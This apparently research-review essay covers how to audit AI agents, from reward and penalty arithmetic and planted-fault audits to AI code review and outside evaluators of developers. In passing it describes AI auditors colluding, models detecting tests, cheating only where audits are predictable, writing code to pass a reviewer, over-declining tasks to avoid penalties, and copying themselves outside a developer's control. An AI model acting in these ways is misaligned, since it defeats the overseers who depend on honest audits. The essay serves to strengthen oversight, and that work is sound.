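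The auditor's reward must also be large enough to prevent collusion. If an agent faces a 10-point penalty and the auditor earns only 5 points for reporting the fault, both gain from a 7-point bribe to keep quiet. Becker and George Stigler proposed in 1974 paying enforcers enough to make such deals unattractive. AI auditors would not need bribes to collude, since two copies of a model might have learned to pass each other's work.

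Designers of blockchains, which are shared records maintained by many independent computers, face a similar difficulty when they pay participants to verify one another's computations. *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) describes the *verifier's dilemma*: if the rules deter all cheating, a verifier does best to report "Success" without checking, but once verifiers stop checking, cheating is safe again. The paper cites studies which found that verifiers on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, often had an incentive to skip their checks.

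Zhao and colleagues prove that no system of rewards and penalties can make it stable for the prover and the verifier both to be honest all the time. The proof assumes that the verifier reports only "Success" or "Fail", that a check of honest work always gives "Success", and that checking has a cost. When every prover is honest, a verifier who skips the checks and reports "Success" every time sends the same reports as one who checks. Any payment rule therefore pays both the same, and the one who skips the checks saves their cost.

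Planted errors remove the second verifier's advantage. The company secretly inserts faults into some of the work and pays the auditor for finding them. If a share f of audited jobs contains a planted fault, the reward is R and a careful audit costs c, checking is worthwhile when

f × R ≥ c

With c = 1 and R = 5, the company has to plant faults in 20% of the audited jobs, the same share that the agent would otherwise corrupt by cheating. With R = 50, it has to plant them in only 2%, or 32 of 1,600 daily audits. In both cases the rewards average 1 point per audit, so the company pays the auditor roughly what her time is worth, and she earns it only if she pays attention. The company also learns her detection rate from the planted faults, which it needs for the deterrence condition.

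Planting faults works only if they are hard to distinguish from real ones. An auditor who can recognise the planted faults will look for them and ignore the real ones, and a model trained as an auditor might learn to do this without anyone noticing. Someone also has to remove the planted faults before the work goes into use.

Zhao and colleagues note that simple planted errors work well against lazy verifiers, but that malicious verifiers are harder to handle because someone must check their reports. A blockchain has no central authority to do that, so their mechanism compares reports from several verifiers. A company can check reports more easily because it can keep a private list of the faults it planted. It still has to keep paying for the audits, so it has replaced many small decisions about whether to audit with one larger decision about a budget.

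### What a model can lose

In all these games, the agent knows the odds and wants to avoid the penalty. It is less clear what an AI model could lose. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" narrowly, to mean that the training signal makes a behaviour more likely. A penalty in this sense is a low reward that changes the model's parameters, so the model doesn't need to fear punishment or be aware of the rules.

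After training, an overseer can still influence an agent through incentives. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, argues that a real incentive for a deployed agent must meet three conditions. The overseer must be able to set it and the agent must be able to observe it before acting; it must depend on verified results; and it must change what the agent can do or receive. A larger computing budget for agents that pass their audits could qualify, but a threat in the prompt does not. The threat may still influence the model, as any other text would.

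Su tested this in 240 runs, with two models on 60 tasks, and found that incentive wording had no detectable effect on verified success. The study is small, and most of Su's other evidence comes from simulations. The study also measured task success, so it provides little evidence about whether threats reduce cheating.

Other experiments with prompted models give conflicting results. In *Law in Silico* (2025), language models played people deciding whether to commit crimes. Simulated crime fell as the described consequences became harsher, and disappeared in all three scenarios when serious consequences were likely. But a model can predict that prison deters people even if no penalty would deter the model itself.

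*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a game in which players contribute tokens and, in one version, can pay to punish each other. The option to punish raised human players' final-round contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered model players' by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, depending on the size of the model. The models weren't trained in the game, so the result doesn't show how they would respond if punishment changed their parameters.

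A penalty on a deployed agent also works only if the agent persists. In Su's model, an agent whose memory and record the overseer can wipe at any time has no future benefits to lose, so only immediate rewards can influence it. Shutting down one copy of a model after an audit does not change how the next copy behaves, because both run on the same parameters. To change that behaviour, the developer has to retrain the model.

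### A trader, a risk manager and a coding model

Bańka and Chudziak (2026) also tested what happens when audits are few and claims are many, in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*. One copy of GPT-4.1 played a trader who proposed financial transactions, and another played a risk manager who approved or rejected them. The trader knew whether a transaction was meant to reduce risk or to speculate, and could attach four claims that the manager could check. Audits happened with a set probability. The researchers ran each setting on 1,000 simulated proposals.

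At a 30% audit rate, they varied the trader's gain V from an improper approval and its loss L after a failed audit. A trader that also forfeits the gain when it fails an audit should be honest if 0.3 × (V + L) is at least V, assuming that audits are perfect and ignoring the cost of writing reports. (Bańka and Chudziak's own condition includes that cost, but with the signs reversed.)

| Setting | V | L | 0.3 × (V + L) | Should audits deter cheating? | Approved proposals that broke the limits |
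|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 2 | 0.9 | No, but nearly | 0.2% |
| High temptation | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | No | 0.4% |
| Severe penalty | 1 | 4 | 1.5 | Yes | 0.0% |

The last column follows the order the theory predicts, but the differences are tiny. If deterrence had been keeping the trader honest, the rate in the second row should have been much higher. The rate also stayed below 1% with the baseline payoffs and no audits. The trader may have had little inclination to cheat, or the manager's other rules may have stopped it from cheating.

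Bańka and Chudziak conclude that checking one random claim per audit is about as safe as checking all four. Improper approvals were similarly rare, at 0.6% when one claim was checked and 1.0% when all four were. But 26% of full audits failed, while no single-claim audit did. Perhaps the trader became more careful, or the faults were contradictions between claims, which checking one claim can't reveal. The result is therefore weak support for relying on spot checks against an agent that tries to cheat.

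The clearest benefit was for honest proposals. The manager approved more than 96% of proposals just within the limits when the trader attached checkable claims, and at most about 9% when it didn't.

Agarwal and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. One wrote programs or declined to answer, and the other tried to write a test that would expose a fault in the program. The training process switched among eight sets of rewards for the pair as their behaviour changed. With this switching, the share of tasks on which the first model submitted a wrong program fell from 61.9% to 28.6%, while with fixed rewards it stayed near 60%.

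This supports adjusting the rewards for both sides during training, although the researchers ran each method only once. The experiment isn't evidence about rare audits, because they ran the standard tests on every program submitted. It also showed that a model can avoid penalties by declining tasks. On a separate set of programming tasks, the model submitted fewer wrong programs than one trained with a fixed right-or-wrong reward, but it declined so many tasks that it also solved fewer.

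### Learning from penalties that rarely come

Suppose a developer rewards every submission that looks finished and audits 1.6% of them, and the audits catch every cheat they examine. If cheating gains 1 point, a penalty of 125 points is twice what is needed to deter an agent that can calculate the expected loss. A model in training has to learn from its own attempts that cheating loses points on average. The average loss is 1 point, but each attempt either gains 1 point or loses 124. The standard deviation is nearly 16 points, so it would take about 1,000 cheating attempts for the average loss to stand out clearly from chance. If the developer audited every submission and set the penalty at 2 points, every cheat would lose exactly 1 point, and the loss would be clear from the first attempt.

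Some training methods also limit the effect of a large penalty. In its standard form, GRPO, the method Agarwal and colleagues used, compares several attempts at the same task. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Take a group of 16 attempts, in which eight honest ones earn 0 and eight cheats earn 1:

- There is an 88% chance that no cheat gets an audit. Each cheat then scores +1 and each honest attempt −1.
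- If an audit catches one cheat, its score can't fall below about −3.9, whether the penalty is a thousand points or a million. The other seven cheats still score above zero.

Even with an enormous penalty, a cheat scores about +0.85 when averaged over both cases. Training would therefore make cheating more common, although the penalty easily satisfies the deterrence condition. A developer could avoid this problem by leaving out the division, but would then have to deal with very noisy rewards.

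A better solution may be to give no reward for unchecked work. A developer can do this by training only on audited attempts, whereas a tax office can't withhold everyone's income until it has audited them. Cheating is then rewarded only if an audit misses it, so the penalty needed to deter it no longer depends on the audit probability p. If audits find half of all cheating, a penalty of twice the gain is enough, compared with 125 times when unaudited attempts are also rewarded. The drawback is that the model learns nothing from the 98.4% of attempts that aren't audited.

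Amodei and colleagues' proposal to show an agent its reward on a random 10% of attempts has this form. Reddy M and Karmakar used their 10% stream of reliable checks to correct their reward model, not to deter cheating, so their method doesn't have this form.

### Audits that a model can predict

An average audit rate of 1.6% deters an agent only if it can't tell which cases the overseer will check. Suppose 80% of the audits fall on a recognisable 10% of the cases. The audit rate for the other 90% is then about 0.36%, and the penalty must be 281 times the gain to deter cheating. If training rewards cheating in one kind of case and penalises it in another, a model can learn to cheat only in the first kind without calculating any of this.

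The deterrence condition has to hold for each kind of case the agent can recognise, which limits how far an overseer can concentrate her audits on risky work. She should audit more often where the agent gains more by cheating, but she should still audit some cases of every recognisable kind where it could gain at all.

If an overseer draws cases at random from the agent's ordinary work after it has finished, the agent can't predict which ones she will audit. Audited and unaudited cases then differ only after the agent has acted, so the difference can't affect what it did. Special test environments lack this advantage because they may look different from the start. In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, some models wrote code that detected when it was being tested.

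### Acts that happen once

Even an unpredictable audit may come too late. Dai and colleagues distinguish between audits before and after an irrevocable decision. A planner who audits an applicant before handing over a resource can withhold it, but if she audits afterwards, the applicant has already benefited and she has to find some other punishment.

Their own mechanism shows how well later audits can work when many decisions remain. A planner repeatedly gives a resource to one of several agents and can't fine them or take the resource back. She uses audits to decide whom to favour in future rounds, and the expected number of audits grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. A million rounds would need roughly twice as many audits as a thousand rounds.

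The threat of a later penalty may not deter an AI system from a single irreversible act, such as copying itself to computers outside its developer's control or destroying the only records of a company's accounts. If the act succeeds, the developer may no longer be able to impose a penalty. Even if it can, the largest penalty might be to retrain the system or shut it down. If the act is worth more to the system than avoiding that penalty, even auditing every such act afterwards would not deter it.

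Training the system after the act doesn't help either, because it changes only what the system does next. The developer could train it on simulated versions of the act beforehand, but this works only if the system treats a real opportunity the same way.

An audit before the act needs no penalty, because the overseer can refuse permission. But auditing a random 1.6% of actions in advance would stop only 1.6% of harmful acts. She therefore has to check every irreversible action in advance, which is feasible only if there are few of them and she can identify them.

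## Whether announced checks are carried out

A rule that every irreversible action needs approval prevents harm only if reviewers examine actions before approving them. A company can announce such a rule in a day, but its reviewers must then decide many times a day how carefully to check. They do the work of checking, while the company bears most of the loss from a mistake.

### When a worker stops checking

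*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) gives a mathematical model of a worker who can do a task herself or delegate it to an AI. If she delegates, she chooses how much effort to spend checking the result, and she redoes the task when she finds an error. She does whatever is best for her, and she is neither careless nor mistaken about the AI.

In their illustrative example, she succeeds 75% of the time on her own and the AI succeeds 65% of the time. She gains 8 points from a success and loses 6 from a failure.

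- Doing the task herself is worth 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 = 4.5 points, minus the effort it takes.
- Delegating it without checking is worth 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1 points and takes no effort.

A worker who is poor at spotting the AI's errors will delegate any task that would take her more than 1.4 points of effort. If she needs 1.3 points, she does the task herself, while a slightly slower colleague who needs 1.5 delegates it and doesn't check the result. This small difference in ability lowers the chance of success from 75% to 65%.

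In this theory, the sudden jumps are between doing the work and delegating it, while the change between checked and unchecked delegation is steep but continuous. The table applies the example's formulas to the slower colleague at different levels of checking skill.

| AI errors she would catch with maximum effort | Effort she chooses (share of maximum) | AI errors she catches |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 0% | 0% |
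| 25% | 10% | 3% |
| 29% | 31% | 11% |
| 33% | 51% | 20% |
| 50% | 77% | 44% |

The worker's employer has more at stake than she does. It gains 14 points from a success, loses 12 from a failure and bears only 30% of the cost of her effort. After the worker in the first row delegates the task, her employer would like her to check as hard as she can, but she doesn't check at all.

A better AI can make this worse. If its success rate rises to 70%, unchecked delegation is worth 3.8 points. A worker who needs one point of effort to do the task herself used to do it for a net 3.5 points. She now delegates it, and the success rate falls from 75% to 70%. Getting better at checking can also lower the success rate. A worker who needs 1.2 points of effort to do the task starts to delegate and check once she is just good enough at checking to prefer it, but she then succeeds only about 72% of the time.

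Huang and colleagues find that paying workers for checking widens the range of abilities at which they check, if the employer can observe it. Tight deadlines and too much faith in the AI narrow that range. They offer little evidence from real work. One clinician read 38 chest X-rays both alone and with the AI's help. Alone, she matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 17 cases. With the AI, she did so in 15 cases and took about a third less time. The AI alone did so in 14 cases. This fits the theory, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance, and Huang and colleagues present the result as an illustration rather than a test.

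### Twice as many pull requests

He and colleagues had much more data, from the company where the load per reviewer doubled. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Among the 564 developers with enough activity to analyse, the average number of pull requests written per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. In He and colleagues' main estimate, AI accounts for a smaller increase, of about 1.5 times.

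The company's total volume grew 3.1 times, while its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

By these figures, if pull requests rose from 1,000 a month to 3,100, the number without any human review rose from 110 to about 990. The number with a written comment also rose, from 390 to about 650, but far more slowly than the total. Some of the shift was company policy, since late in the study the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. A reviewer who approved a change without commenting may also have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong.

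He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it declined slowly. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change also stayed flat or fell slightly. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If reviewers had started approving code that obviously broke the product, their colleagues would have had to undo more of it.

Flat rates are much weaker evidence about the quality of review. A reviewer who approves everything produces a very high merge rate. Reversals include only the faults that somebody notices and undoes instead of patching. The reversal rate also depends on the quality of the code as well as the quality of the review. Suppose 10% of changes are faulty and reviewers miss 20% of those, so 2% of all changes are faulty and get through. If AI halves the share of faulty changes to 5% and hurried reviewers miss 40% of them, the result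 is still 2%, although the false acceptance rate has doubled. When volume triples, a constant 2% means three times as many faults in the product. He and colleagues accept that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. To measure the quality of review, the company could plant faults or have experts re-examine a random sample of approved changes.

Studies of open-source software give mixed evidence on how closely AI-written code is reviewed. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people write with AI are closed without explicit review, and those from developers who don't own the code they change get less scrutiny than work from core members. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five coding agents attract more comments on average than those from humans. More comments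 may mean closer reading, but only if people write them. At He and colleagues' company, review bots wrote about half of all comments.

Reviewers seem to be giving each line of code less attention in large projects. Bodkin and colleagues found that leading open-source AI projects now produce more code, with fewer human review comments per line. Accounts that run fleets of automated agents get far fewer comments per line. They also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying he barely looks at raw code any more.

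### A reviewer built from the same model

OpenAI has a model review every internal pull request, so the check doesn't depend on engineers' diligence. The company can be sure the check happens, and its value depends on how much it finds. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer's training. The reviewer can search the whole repository and run code, which helped it catch more of the serious faults and raise fewer false alarms than a reviewer that sees only the changed lines.

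They deliberately made it miss some faults, because engineers ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms. A comment is worth making if

P(correct) × loss avoided − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

is positive. Suppose the reviewer suspects a fault that would waste an hour. Checking the comment takes ten minutes and a false alarm costs another five. If the suspicion has a 20% chance of being right, the comment is worth 12 − 10 − 4 = −2 minutes, so the reviewer should keep quiet. At 30%, it is worth 18 − 10 − 3.5 = 4.5 minutes. This is sensible for saving time, but an engineer who sees no comments can't conclude that the reviewer had no suspicions.

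Checking a comment can take a long time. In a 2025 talk with the same title, Trębacz said that she had several times thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and learned only after an hour's work that it was right. OpenAI hired experienced engineers to judge comments on other people's code, and they also found it very hard.

Engineers changed their code in response to 53% of the automated reviewer's comments on human-written pull requests and 46% of its comments on those written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding system. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer remains useful on AI-written code. But when they reduced the reviewer's computing budget, its ability to find known faults dropped faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. The test included only faults people had already identified, so it couldn't measure how many both the reviewer and the engineers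 had missed.

The reviewer and the writer are the same underlying model trained for different tasks. If that model is wrong about how a library works, the same error may appear in the code and pass review. Trębacz warned that the model might also learn to write code that gets past the reviewer, and that some staff had begun to treat a clean review as proof that code was safe to release. OpenAI watches for both problems and says that fewer merged changes now need later fixes.

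Bauer (2026), in *Three Ceilings*, argues that shared mistakes will make up a growing proportion of AI errors, because individual mistakes disappear faster as models improve. Suppose a model makes ten errors in a hundred tasks, eight of them individual and two shared with its reviewer. A reviewer that catches three quarters of the individual errors and none of the shared ones stops six of the ten, or 60%. If a later version makes one error of each kind, the same reviewer stops only 0.75 of two, or 38%. Fewer errors get through (1.25 instead of 4), but the reviewer contributes less to that improvement than its earlier record would suggest.

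Bauer, who works at a compliance firm, cites a 2025 study in which AI judges' scores correlated strongly with how similar each judge was to the model it judged. A company can reduce this problem by using a model from another developer as the reviewer, though models trained on much the same text may still share some mistakes.

### Why firms might deploy without checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the argument from individual workers to the whole economy. In their theory, AI takes over a task when automating it costs less than a person's wage. A firm can afford to check the result only if the check costs less than B, the most it is worth paying to check that task. (They call B the verification budget, although it applies to a single task.) The two costs are

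cost to automate = i / K
cost to check = w × t / S

Here i is how hard the task is to automate, and K represents computing power and accumulated knowledge. The expert who checks the work has wage w and experience S, and t is the time before the outcome shows whether the work was good.

For example, suppose an expert earns £100 an hour, has an experience score of 5, and can spend up to £200 on a check. The firm can then afford to check work whose results appear within ten hours. If AI takes over the routine tasks junior staff used to learn from, and the next generation of experts scores only 2.5, the limit falls to five hours. Meanwhile, K keeps growing, so AI can take over more tasks. A growing number of tasks become cheap to automate but too expensive to check, which Catalini and colleagues call the runaway risk zone.

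Two other effects push in the same direction. Experienced people become scarce, so their wages may rise. And when experts check an AI's work, developers can use their corrections as data for automating more of what the experts do.

A firm may still deploy an AI that it can't afford to check, because other people bear part of the damage. If deploying without checks saves the firm £1,000 and causes £3,000 of expected damage, of which customers and the public bear £2,500, the firm gains £500 while society as a whole loses £2,000. A competitor that refuses to deploy unchecked AI will have higher costs.

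This is a plausible account of the incentive, but much of the conclusion is built into the equations' assumptions. The main version takes the wage and the checking budget as given and counts a task as automated whenever AI is cheaper, even if nobody can check the result. A firm that expected to pay for the damage would leave some of those tasks to people. Catalini and colleagues agree that liability and insurance would encourage more checking, and recommend both.

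The formula for the cost of checking is also questionable. It includes the expert's full wage until the outcome is known, although she can do other work while she waits. Catalini and colleagues justify this by saying that she remains responsible for the outcome during that time. That may be fair for an investor whose fund is at risk, but an engineer who approves a code change is still available for other work before all its bugs have appeared.

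Checking doesn't have to get harder, either. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) points out that better tools should make a check easier if it is difficult only because nobody has invested in tools for it. Ma proposed that authors structure their work so each reader can check it in less time. Trębacz and colleagues found that their reviewer could catch a large share of known serious faults with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. Catalini and colleagues reply that AI reviewers create false confidence because they share the blind spots of what they check. Their equations include a large penalty for this, but they assume its size rather than measure it.

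The company that He and colleagues describe fits part of the prediction, because it responded to a large increase in AI-written code by moving much of the checking to AI. The theory also predicts hidden damage, which hasn't been found there. The available measures would miss much of it, so the argument remains unsettled.

Liability may do less than Catalini and colleagues hope. Bauer studies firms that promise to pay if their AI-assisted advice is wrong. A firm can't pay more than it has, and courts may also refuse to enforce a penalty far larger than the client's loss. He considers six kinds of professional work in four jurisdictions. In eight of the 24 combinations, insurers' decision to exclude generative AI from coverage starting in January 2026 made the firm's ability to pay the tighter limit.

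### Who can enforce a developer's promise

AI developers face this incentive when they promise to check their own systems. A check that delays a new model costs its developer sales, while everyone shares the risk of skipping it. A commitment to keep checking therefore benefits the developer only if it can resist the temptation to stop, and promises that nobody else can enforce are the easiest to abandon.

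In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The original pledge had attached a clear consequence to a failed check, but Anthropic would have fallen behind by pausing, and no outsider could make it pause. The new policy exempts Anthropic from pausing when a rival is close, which is when a pause would hurt a developer most.

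OpenAI's September commitment to safety cases before frontier training runs would move a check earlier. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The earlier timing is useful because Bodkin and colleagues note that recent high-profile incidents involved models that their developers had not released. A check just before release would have come too late. But if the company that wants to start a training run also decides whether its safety case is good enough, it has a strong reason to approve it.

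Outside evaluators can make such a decision harder to hide. Anthropic promised in September to embed them in the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

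| Level | What evaluators can examine | Whether they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit) | A narrow question | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third (METR) | Nearly what employees can see | On similar terms to the second level |

At the upper two levels, evaluators may publicly object to a redaction but may not reveal what was redacted. This gives METR much more freedom than Anthropic seems to have wanted at first. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish.

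METR's main power is to tell the public what it finds. Anthropic can't veto its findings on risks and incidents, but that doesn't give METR the power to stop a training run. Bad publicity may change a company's behaviour when customers, employees or regulators care about the finding. It is less reliable when the company believes stopping would let a competitor get ahead.

CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that most evaluators are small nonprofits and that nobody has settled how to fund them. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in, or depend financially on, the companies they assess. If developers pay, an evaluator may worry about losing its next contract, and if donors pay, there may be too few evaluators for the number of new models. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, so a developer could avoid a critic even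 if it paid no evaluators.

Evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would help only if staff believed the interviews would stay private.

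On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, for a first phase of embedded assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge of the kind of access employees have. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and, according to Mowshowitz, didn't mention the pledge. He hopes the first phase will lead to fuller access.

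Companies that signed the accord in September promised to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A signatory that gave its evaluator very little access could still claim to have kept its promise, and one that appointed nobody would risk only its reputation and its relations with the government.

Illinois law requires annual audits starting in 2028, so a developer can't cancel them by revising its own policy or skip a year because a rival is catching up. It can still lobby legislators to weaken the law before the audits begin. How much the audits achieve will also depend on how thorough they have to be and what a developer must do if it fails one, since a company might treat a small fine as an ordinary cost of business.

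Bodkin and colleagues have designed a check whose rules include the consequence from the start. In a *comprehension audit*, independent auditors pick a significant piece of research or engineering, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and question the people responsible for it. These people have to explain the design, how the code behaves and how they did the work, without help from an AI. They need less detailed knowledge of the findings, and they aren't expected to explain model behavior that nobody in the field understands. No one person has to understand everything, as long as someone on the team understands each key aspect.

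A team that failed an audit would have to stop work on that piece, and on any release that depends on it, until it could pass. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its permission to release anything and have to withdraw affected releases. Teams could appeal. Because auditors would check only a sample of the work, the audits would take a small share of the company's time, and the prospect of one might encourage people to read what their agents produce.

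Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for advanced AI that makes continued development depend on this kind of evidence. Anthropic, for example, counts Claude as "leading" a piece of research when it does most of the work from a general request and a person supervises and approves the result. The definition doesn't require that person to understand what they approve. A comprehension audit would expose a lack of understanding, but a team that understands its code and prepares well for the auditors' questions could still miss a hidden safety flaw. The developer would also have to let the auditors' verdict stop its work. Unless a contract or law bound the developer to do so, it could withdraw its consent after the first expensive failure.
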